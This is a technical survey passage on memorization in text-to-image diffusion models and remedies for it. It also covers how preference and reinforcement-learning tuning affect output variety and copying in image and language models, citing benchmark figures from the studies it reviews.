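Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the transition point for a memorized prompt varied with the starting noise, which earlier work had treated as unimportant for preventing copies. When they altered the noise to make the first gap between the predictions smaller, the transition came earlier.

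They built two remedies on this. The first adjusts a whole batch of starting noise in a few steps and still delays guidance, but not for as long. They could then switch guidance on at noise levels between 900 and 840, instead of 780 to 720, and get less copying for a similar match to the prompt. The second adjusts each image's noise until the first gap falls below a target, then applies guidance from the first step. In Joo and colleagues' later comparison, one setting of this second method averaged an SSCD score of about 0.23 on the 500 memorized prompts, compared with about 0.55 for the unmodified model.

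Full guidance throughout generation is therefore not enough to produce a copy, even for a memorized prompt. Han and colleagues suggest that their adjusted noise starts outside the basin. But they choose noise for which the two predictions are already close, which also weakens guidance at the first step, at any guidance scale.

Han and colleagues adjusted the batches using "sharpness", the largest drop in log p(prompt given x) that a small change to the noisy image x can cause. High sharpness means that the image lies on a steep slope, where the gap between the predictions is also large. Jeon, Kim and No took a related approach in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2025). According to *You Don't Need All That Attention*, they linked memorization to sharp regions of a model's learned probability landscape and proposed adjusting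 the starting noise to avoid them.

In the landscape described earlier, a memorized picture resembles a narrow spike, rather than the broad hill of an ordinary subject with many possible pictures. The steepness of the spike is separate from the crispness of the picture, so even a blurry photograph could have a very steep spike. Evidence that copies come from steep landscapes is therefore not evidence that a model tuned to make crisper pictures will copy more.

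### Strength and direction

Joo and colleagues separated the direction of the guidance signal from its strength while studying a remedy for memorization based on cross-attention, the part of the network that determines how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. In memorized prompts, a few tokens often receive an unusually large share of the attention. The remedy spreads attention over neighboring tokens during the first few steps. Throughout generation, it also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and reduces the weight of the empty positions after them to a tenth.

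This changes both the length and the direction of the difference between the two predictions. The researchers therefore generated images with the new length and the old direction, and with the old length and the new direction. The unmodified model had an average SSCD score of 0.547. Changing only the length reduced it to 0.499, and changing only the direction reduced it to 0.343. Changing both gave 0.346, no better than changing only the direction.

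For this remedy, the direction of guidance mattered much more than its strength. The result covers only the changes in strength that the remedy happened to produce, so it does not conflict with the evidence that large cuts in the guidance scale reduce copying. But it does count against the idea that memorization simply rises and falls with the scale. When Joo and colleagues raised the weight of the prompt's words from normal to double, with the rest of the remedy in place, SSCD scores first rose and then returned to about their original level. The images also matched the prompt better. In one case, a guitar that should have been blue changed from brown to blue.

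The remedy in *You Don't Need All That Attention* also changes the direction. At each step it finds the tokens with unusually high attention and computes a second prompted prediction with their influence reduced. Guidance then pushes toward this new prediction and away from the original one:

guided prediction = unprompted + s × (new prompted − unprompted) − r × (original prompted − unprompted)

Here r sets how strongly the method pushes away from the memorized picture. The method works much better on some kinds of copy than on others. At its most effective settings for each group of strongly memorized prompts, it reduced the average SSCD score in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.875 to 0.079 for verbatim copies, but only from 0.776 to 0.517 for template copies. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, it reduced the average score for template copies from 0.735 to 0.193.

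At a guidance scale of 1, the remedies had less effect. This remedy reduced the score only from 0.571 to 0.403, and Wen and colleagues' method left it almost unchanged at 0.569. According to the paper, most remedies work by altering the guidance signal, so they have less to alter when guidance is off. The remaining copying comes from the model's ordinary prediction with the prompt.

Only 39 of the 500 benchmark prompts produced images scoring above 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3.0, a newer model. Researchers had found those prompts by testing older models, so the benchmark could miss other pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.0 may have memorized.

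### A peak at moderate guidance

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* found that copying peaked at a moderate guidance scale. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 captioned three-dimensional objects generated new shapes from the training captions at guidance scales of 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Copying was measured by comparing how close the generated shapes were to the training set with how close a set of held-out real shapes were. It was low at 0 and 1, highest at 3, and lower again at every higher scale. The same pattern appeared in a model almost five times as large and in one that used class labels instead of captions.

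One caption was "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base". The table shows the distance from each generated shape to the closest training shape, based on silhouettes from ten viewpoints.

| Guidance scale | Distance | Caption of the closest training shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,748 | A cartoonish machine gun |
| 1 | 3,482 | A vase |
| 3 | 1,076 | The lamp with this caption |
| 5 | 4,202 | A slender cylinder with a circular base |
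| 7 | 4,134 | A slender cylinder with a circular base |
| 10 | 2,610 | A table lamp with a shade |

At a guidance scale of 3, the model closely reproduced the training lamp. At higher scales, it seemed to exaggerate one part of the caption, such as the base or the shade, and lose the rest. The researchers selected this example because it shows the pattern clearly, so it illustrates their explanation but does not test it.

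Kim and colleagues' formula for the last step suggests another possible reason: a higher guidance scale multiplies any remaining difference between the two predictions, so very strong guidance can push the output past the stored example. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong guidance can carry samples outside the data, which is consistent with this explanation.

The measurement has two weaknesses. Majhi and Bagchi showed that this kind of test can register a narrower distribution as copying. But that cannot easily explain the fall in measured copying above 3, because stronger guidance should keep narrowing the distribution. The second weakness is more serious. Malformed shapes are also far from every training example, so the fall may partly reflect worse shapes. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* recommends comparing copying scores only between sets of similar quality.

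Copying may also peak at a different guidance setting for images. In a matched comparison with the same captions, the paper's image model copied more than its 3D model. With memorized prompts, Stable Diffusion copied more at a guidance setting of 7.5 than at 1, but with only two settings to compare, the peak could be between them or above 7.5.

### Ordinary captions and vague ones

The prompts in the main copying benchmark are specific captions that the model has tied to specific pictures. Jain and colleagues observe that many contain names of celebrities or films with little further description, such as a headline about Emma Watson playing Belle in *Beauty and the Beast*. Fame may play a role in these cases, but the famous name is already in the prompt. Other prompts concern much less famous things, including small podcasts and a Honda quad bike for sale in New Haven, Connecticut.

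For ordinary captions, however, the evidence suggests that guidance does not make a model copy the training picture with the same caption. *You Don't Need All That Attention* used 200 LAION captions as examples of prompts that the models had not memorized. With no remedy for memorization in place, the average SSCD score between a generated picture and the training picture with the same caption was 0.074 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.069 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. But this test would miss a copy of a different picture, such as a famous photograph with another caption that the model produced from a generic prompt.

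*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* also varied how specific the captions were. The researchers described the same training shapes with phrases, sentences or paragraphs and trained a model on each version. Copying increased with more detailed captions, and with 16 narrow class labels instead of 6 broad ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that a vague caption fits many training examples, while a distinctive one identifies its own. But each model was tested with the same kind of description it was trained on, so the experiment does not show what a model trained on detailed captions does when a user types only "a lamp".

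## Image models before and after preference and aesthetic tuning

Researchers have compared models before and after tuning to measure its effect on image quality, style and variety, but they have hardly done this at all for copying.

### How developers tune image models

Aesthetic tuning can work with very few pictures. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes an image model that Meta trained on 1.1 billion images and then tuned on just 2,000 hand-picked ones. Automatic filters first reduced billions of candidates to 200,000, partly using signals such as the number of likes. Annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the final set. The specialists were told to favor vibrant colors, strong contrast and uncluttered backgrounds and to avoid monochrome pictures, so the tuning set had a recognizable style.

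Dai and colleagues assumed that the model could already make beautiful pictures and that tuning would restrict it to those. Raters compared pairs of pictures without seeing the prompts. They found the tuned model's picture more appealing in 82.9% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts, and in 91.2% on prompts based on real users' requests. But because raters judged one pair at a time, a model could win these comparisons even if it gave every picture the same lighting and composition.

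Training lasted at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures each, or about 480 passes through the set. Dai and colleagues stopped there because longer training would overfit the model and make it less general. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that Stable Diffusion, though trained on billions of images, readily memorizes a small new set when fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. It memorizes less with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Aesthetic tuning could therefore create new copies, but only of the hand-picked photographs, which need not be famous.

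Direct preference methods train on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, applied Diffusion-DPO to two base models using LoRA. The tuned models generally produced more attractive pictures with better spelling. However, *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that longer training can make pictures saturated and distorted, because training the model away from rejected pictures also makes it worse at producing preferred ones.

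*Diffusion-SDPO* also compares SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, with a version tuned by Diffusion-DPO. The tuned version won 63% of comparisons according to one learned preference score, HPS v2, but only 48% according to another, PickScore, so whether tuning improved the model depends on the score used.

Reinforcement learning optimizes such a score directly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) identifies *Flow-GRPO* (2025) as the first successful use in image generation of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language models. Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, from 63% to 95%. A related method, DanceGRPO, follows the same basic procedure:

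1. Generate a group of pictures for one prompt, adding noise along the way so that they differ.
2. Score each finished picture with a reward model.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Make the generation steps behind above-average pictures more likely, and the others less likely.

The division in the third step magnifies small differences. If two pictures score 0.80 and two score 0.81, their adjusted scores are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8.

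### How a slight advantage takes over

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, model how reward maximization changes the mix of outputs for a prompt. If w is the share of one kind of picture and r is its average reward, then

rate of change of w = w × (r − average reward over all kinds)

In a model of tuning without a penalty, each kind of picture's share after training time t is proportional to its original share times exp(t × r), where r is its reward. If two kinds start at 50% each, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, the first has a 73% share after 100 units of time and 99% after 460. A smaller gap in rewards would slow this process but not change the outcome. The same formula gives the optimum for penalized tuning when t is replaced by 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty, so training longer without a penalty has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

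Liu and colleagues saw this narrowing with a generic prompt, "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute". After ordinary Flow-GRPO tuning, the pictures had nearly identical facial expressions and camera angles. The researchers had left out the penalty for moving away from the original model because it slowed the gains in quality. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) explains that Flow-GRPO includes this penalty to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that a moderate penalty reduced such exploitation early in a FLUX.2 model's training without lowering any of the final rewards.

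The timing of the penalty matters too. When Liu and colleagues made pictures share their early generation steps, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in variety. The usual penalty is weakest in this period because it divides by the amount of noise added at each step. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a stronger early constraint and gave a bonus to pictures of uncommon kinds. With these changes and at similar quality, the average perceptual distance between pictures rose from 0.128 to 0.152 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.138 to 0.158 in FLUX.1-dev. Both figures in each pair come from tuned models, so the increase doesn't measure how much variety tuning had removed.

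### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared FLUX.1-dev with several tuned versions of itself. By "preference mode collapse" they mean that a tuned model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four dimensions:

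- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits with different ages, ethnicities, genders and facial features. The score is the average similarity between the generated faces, according to a face recognition network.
- **Style.** The prompts name one of 27 styles from WikiArt, a collection of paintings. The test finds the painting closest in style to each generated picture and counts how many different paintings come up. It then adjusts for sample size and divides by the result for real paintings.
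- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats on a white background. The score measures how much the objects' positions differ between pictures made from the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, contrast or brightness, and the score adds up how widely these three properties vary.

The main reward was HPS-v2.1, a model trained on people's choices between pictures. In some runs, the researchers added CLIP similarity to the reward. SRPO is another tuning method, and "corrected reward" is the researchers' own method.

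| Tuning method | Reward | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tone spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | HPS-v2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| Corrected reward | HPS-v2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
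| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| Corrected reward | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

With HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO reduced style coverage by 75% and tone spread by 59%, and made faces more alike. When prompted for dark "low key" lighting or black and white, the models tuned with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced their usual look instead.

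Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from five models and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untuned model's set 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO's 10.3% and Flow-GRPO's 7.7%.

These prompts are mostly specific and ask for different faces, styles and tones, so a low score partly means that the model has stopped following instructions. Only the layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt, so it is the best guide to what happens when a user repeats a simple request. It fell from 0.563 to 0.389 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.488 with DanceGRPO.

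The choice of reward strongly affects which kinds of variety a model loses. When CLIP similarity was added to the reward, models tuned with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO produced faces no more alike than the untuned model's, but their images still varied less in style, layout and tone.

A higher reward also did not mean better pictures by other measures. Flow-GRPO raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367, but GenEval accuracy fell from 66.3% to 51.7%, and the average rating from a separate beauty predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89.

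### A reward model's taste for gloss

Chen and colleagues give an example of the reward model HPS-v2.1 wrongly giving a picture a high score. The prompt asked for minimalism, but the picture came out oily and over-rendered, and a human rater gave it a low score.

HPS-v2.1 is a version of CLIP. It converts the picture and the prompt each into a list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. This single number has to reflect both how well the picture fits the prompt and how much people tend to like pictures of that kind. If glossy, detailed pictures often won in the preference data, the model could learn to reward gloss whatever the prompt.

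In a made-up example, a plain picture scores 0.20 for fitting the prompt and 0.05 for finish, while an oily one scores 0.12 and 0.15. The oily picture has the higher total, 0.27 to 0.25, even though it fits the prompt much less well. Reinforcement learning then makes such pictures more common.

Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for a glossy picture. Chen and colleagues developed this into a general correction that replaces the hand-picked word with a learned list of numbers, b. If e is the list that represents the prompt, the corrected version is

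corrected prompt = (e − b) + 1.5 × [(e + b) − (e − b)]

with e + b and e − b first rescaled to length 1. The formula has the same form as the guidance rule, but it changes the reward and not the process of making a picture. With the image model frozen, the researchers first adjusted b over 3,000 steps to give the untuned model's own pictures a high reward. They then froze b and tuned the image model. The correction may work because it shifts the reward toward the look of ordinary untuned pictures, which are less glossy.

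The resulting model's images were more varied than the untuned model's on all four dimensions, and the HPS-v2.1 score still rose from 0.310 to 0.343. In a blind comparison of five models on 100 prompts, evaluators preferred its images overall 48.2% of the time.

The comparison with other methods is not entirely fair, because this model trained for 20 steps in the second stage, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300. SRPO also ran for 20 steps and kept much of its variety. Adding the correction to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings gives a better test. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tone spread from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the untuned model's values. The HPS-v2.1 score rose only to 0.319, versus 0.361 for ordinary DanceGRPO. Weaker optimization of the original reward could explain some of the preserved variety, but not why variety exceeded the untuned model's.

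### The frontier between satisfaction and variety

A user choosing an illustration needs several good options, not four near-copies of the highest-scoring one. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) set a minimum acceptable reward, or floor. They take the original model's outputs for a prompt, discard every picture below the floor and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. They prove that no other way of guaranteeing the floor gives more variety, and that raising the floor can only reduce variety. The best possible combinations of floor and variety form the "satisfaction–diversity frontier".

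The proof assumes that discarding pictures never increases variety, which is not true of every measure of variety. If a model draws a lighthouse equally often by day, at dusk and at night, discarding the dusk pictures can increase the average distance between the remaining pictures. Zhai and colleagues restrict the theorem to measures that satisfy the assumption and test average distance by experiment.

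Ordinary preference tuning instead keeps favoring higher rewards even among pictures that are already good enough. The experiments compare the two objectives by steering frozen models during generation. FK steering and DAS optimize only for reward. SatisDive, the researchers' own method, penalizes pictures that score well below the best of the batch and encourages differences among the good ones. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev with four pictures per prompt.

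| Steering method | Average reward | Lowest reward in the batch | Average distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.65 | 8.60 | 0.663 |
| FK steering | 10.07 | 9.54 | 0.306 |
| DAS | 10.26 | 10.06 | 0.059 |
| SatisDive | 10.03 | 9.39 | 0.555 |

SatisDive achieved about 90% of FK steering's gain in average reward and kept most of the original variety. Reward can therefore improve modestly without a severe loss of variety, but pursuing the last increments can reduce variety substantially.

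These figures probably overstate what tuning would do. Steering methods such as DAS can duplicate promising pictures partway through generation, so all four results may come from the same unfinished picture. Zhai and colleagues prove that the results always share one origin in the limit of infinitely strong steering if a single candidate has the highest reward. A new batch would start from different noise and could still look different, whereas tuning affects every batch.

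Removing DAS's reward for exceeding the floor does not solve the problem by itself. On another model, SANA-1.6B, this change raised the average distance only from 0.016 to 0.066.

### A style, a face or a training image?

In these experiments, the models converged most clearly on a smooth, glossy and often overexposed style. In some runs they also converged on similar faces and layouts. The style comes from what the reward model scores highly, so it poorly matches a prototype in the sense of the training data's most common features. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a mild preference for something rare overcomes the original frequencies.

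Chen and colleagues' style test comes closest to a search for particular works, but it counts the nearest paintings without measuring how near they are. Lower coverage means the generated pictures resemble fewer paintings in style, which could happen without copying.

In some of their examples, models tuned with DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO failed to render Iron Man and Big Chungus, an internet meme based on Bugs Bunny, although the prompts named them. These pictures were selected, so they don't measure how often this happens. But they show that tuning can weaken a model's ability to render a famous character instead of making the model produce that character by default.

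Searches of the preprint literature found no study that measures how closely an image model's outputs resemble its training images before and after preference or aesthetic tuning, although one may exist elsewhere. That such tuning increases copying is therefore a prediction with little direct evidence for or against it.

The question is hard to answer partly because studies of tuning and copying often use different models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes that SDXL has few verified pairs of memorized pictures and captions. The researchers therefore had to fine-tune SDXL on 51 known pairs before testing their remedy on it. The remedy uses reinforcement learning to steer generation away from copies, so reinforcement learning doesn't inherently increase copying, and its effect depends on the reward.

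The closest substitutes for the missing study compare Stable Diffusion with community fine-tunes, which are versions that users trained further on pictures of their choice. Webster took prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1 produce copies and tried them on two of these fine-tunes: OpenJourney, which was trained on pictures from the commercial image generator Midjourney, and Realistic Vision, which specialized in photorealistic images.

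| Model | Exact copies of the caption's own picture | Exact copies of another picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Webster concludes that Realistic Vision made the problem worse, and the first column supports this. But the total across the three columns fell from 153 to 137 for Realistic Vision and to 116 for OpenJourney. The choice of prompts favors a decline, because the test left out prompts that trigger copies only in the tuned models.

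Majhi and Bagchi found slightly less copying in a later version of Realistic Vision, 5.1, than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model it was based on. Their audit detected copying for 35 of 61 pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 in Realistic Vision 5.1, and the typical similarity to the original pictures fell from 0.235 to 0.183. The audit had also detected copying of 29 of those 30 pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the fine-tune seems to have inherited its copies.

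Neither comparison involves preference tuning or generic prompts. But a direct test looks feasible, because *Diffusion-SDPO* and other studies have preference-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its training images come from the public LAION collection. Researchers could give the original and tuned models the same generic prompts and starting noise, then search LAION for close matches to the outputs, using comparable pictures that the models were not trained on as controls. Repeating the test with memorized captions would help show whether tuning had changed what the model stores or only how often it reproduces it from a generic prompt.

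## Language models before and after preference tuning

Researchers have measured both copying and variety before and after tuning in language models, but not in image models. Tuning usually reduces variety, but its effect on copying differs between models.

Developers tune a language model in several stages, only some of which involve preferences. In the usual first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers from people or other models. DPO or RLHF then trains it on preferences. A last stage often uses reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a math answer is right. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these stages.

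### How much variety each stage removes

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested base and tuned models on choosing random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing creatively, all tasks that reward unpredictability. The base models consistently did better. Tuned models favored the number 7 when every number should have been equally likely, and in some game positions they were almost fully predictable.

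*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 leading models produced much less variety than human writers. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark includes requests such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die, and its score is the number of answers that differ in substance. Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones, so tuning may not be the only cause.

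*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines where the loss occurs in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The developers trained three lines of models from a base model with 7 billion parameters. Think models reason step by step before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from math problems to stories and contested opinions, the researchers generated 16 answers and measured the average distance between their meanings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

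| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both model lines that used it. DPO, the preference stage, accounted for 23 of the 66 percentage points that the Instruct line lost, but only 4 points in the Think line. The Think model had little variety left to lose by then, so this small effect does not show that DPO is harmless.

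Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from more sources. But the developers built the Instruct model from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, so the Instruct model regained some lost variety, and the retraining itself may have contributed.

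Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on math problems and less than 10% on one coding test. RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

The narrowing affected content more than wording. In story writing, the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the Think model, while a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the tuned models' stories better more than 97% of the time. A model can write much the same story in new words each time without copying any existing text.

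### Why supervised fine-tuning can go either way

Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a paper from September 2026. Its measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

collision probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each p is the probability of one possible answer. In the earlier example of typicality bias, three answers had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before tuning and about 92%, 7% and 1% afterward. Tuning raised their collision probability from 0.38 to about 0.85.

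The paper divides a model's collision probability by that of a target population, such as survey respondents. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies more than they do. Two kinds of error can push the ratio in opposite directions:

- **Too few examples.** Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and two models trained on different small samples end up at 70–30 and 30–70. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50.
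- **A preference not yet learned.** If people split 90–10 and the model is still at 60–40, its collision probability is 0.52 instead of 0.82.

Both errors shrink as the model's distribution gets closer to the population's. The paper proves that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's.

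To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started with more variety than human programmers and two with less. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

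On this account, the Olmo models narrowed during supervised fine-tuning because they learned from narrow examples. More data would not help in the same way in preference tuning, because the optimum itself can be narrow.

### What tuned models converge on

In most of the documented examples, the answers that tuned models repeat are stock material. If tuning led models to famous texts, those answers should be recognizable as particular works.

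Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often used the same name, Dr. Amelia, and the same relationship between doctor and patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some with nonsense. The researchers mainly compared DPO with their own tuning method, so these stories do not show how much repetition DPO added.

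The same convergence can occur across models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each, and described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and a nearly identical prompt, and reanalyzed answers from 43 models that the original team had shared. Time was a river in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the shared ones. Weaving made up only 3.3% of the shared answers, so they had one dominant image and many rare ones.

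Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the original study's measure exaggerates convergence. The study counted a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

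"Time is a river" is a common metaphor that belongs to no single work. It fits the second link in the chain, convergence on a prototype, but not the third. The figures do not compare any model with its own base version, so they cannot show that tuning made this metaphor dominant.

Jokes are a more likely case of convergence on existing texts. According to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), Jentzsch and Kersting found in 2023 that over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes similar clusters in more recent output, including jokes about skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. A joke retold online may appear many times in training data, so a language model could memorize it as an image model can memorize a duplicated picture. But a widely told joke is rarely a famous work with a known author, and these results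 again lack a comparison with a base model.

Models can also converge on a widely repeated idea without converging on any particular text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most frequent of 16 answers to each question, accuracy fell for every model because the models kept giving the misconception.

### Is the lost variety still in the model?

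A tuned model may repeat itself because it can no longer produce alternatives or because it doesn't produce them by default. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the strength of typicality bias, tested this with a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee at once, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke several times. Even if the model usually gives the same typical joke when asked for one, a typical answer to a request for five is a list of different jokes.

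Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct prompting. The method doesn't change the model, so the tuned model must still have been able to produce the more varied writing.

Asking a model to list several answers may matter more than asking it to state their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for many answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

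Asking for a list is also an easier test than making independent requests, because the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. These experiments show that the model can still produce alternatives, but not that it would produce them in the same proportions as before tuning.

*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that developers need to change training, after a sampling method meant to increase variety had little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The rare metaphors already appeared under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt could make them more common.

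Part of the narrowing may come from the chat format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers for the start of each speaker's turn make a tuned model's answers more alike, even at high temperature. A study that uses these markers only with the tuned model therefore changes both the tuning and the format. Step-by-step reasoning seems to matter less. When Karouzos and colleagues switched it off in the Think models, the models recovered almost none of their lost variety.

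Strong tuning can also make alternatives harder to reach by prompting. In their experiment on cultural contrasts, Dierking and colleagues told the models to answer from the side opposed to their training, and the models became worse at this as training continued. In most failures, they could not identify which answer matched the requested side. Further training on that identification task restored much of the ability while mostly preserving the trained default. This suggests that tuning had suppressed the other perspective without erasing it, although the extra training may have taught part of it again.

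The same distinction applies to memorized texts. A tuned model may stop producing a passage by default but still be able to reproduce it when prompted.

### Copying before and after tuning

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a text consists of word sequences already on the web. Their Creativity Index compares the text with 900 million web documents. For a given minimum length L, a word counts as unique if it isn't part of any sequence of L or more words that also appears in those documents. For example, if the longest match containing a word is seven words long, the word is not unique at lengths of 5, 6 or 7, but is unique at 8. The index adds up the shares of unique words at each length, so a lower value means more overlap with existing text.

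Lu and colleagues gave models an opening sentence from a novel and had them continue it. They compared the base versions of GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by RLHF. The tuned versions' index was 30.1% lower on average when only exact matches with existing text counted, and 8.9% lower when close paraphrases also counted. The base models' writing may already have resembled existing passages in meaning, and tuning may have brought the wording closer too. The researchers suspect that tuning taught the models a style that people prefer.

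A lower index does not prove that a model copied a particular document, because heavier use of stock phrases would lower it too.

Later measurements on a newer model suggest the opposite. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, a tuned version of it. In one test, they gave each model the beginning of a web or book passage and counted the continuation as a copy if it largely matched the original. In another, they asked for stories, poems and speeches and measured their 11-gram overlap with the Pile, a large public text collection.

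| Measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages copied | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Book passages copied | about 16% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 11-gram overlap, stories | 17.3% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| 11-gram overlap, poems | 12.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| 11-gram overlap, speeches | 22.3% | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Creativity Index, stories | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.488 |
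| Creativity Index, poems | 0.472 | 0.548 | 0.654 |
| Creativity Index, speeches | 0.393 | 0.349 | 0.398 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in copied web and book passages. In stories and speeches, it slightly increased long overlaps, which the later stages reduced. The Creativity Index ended higher than in the base model for all three kinds of writing, though only barely for speeches. The two studies used different models, tuning data and text collections, so the direction of the effect may depend on the tuning recipe.

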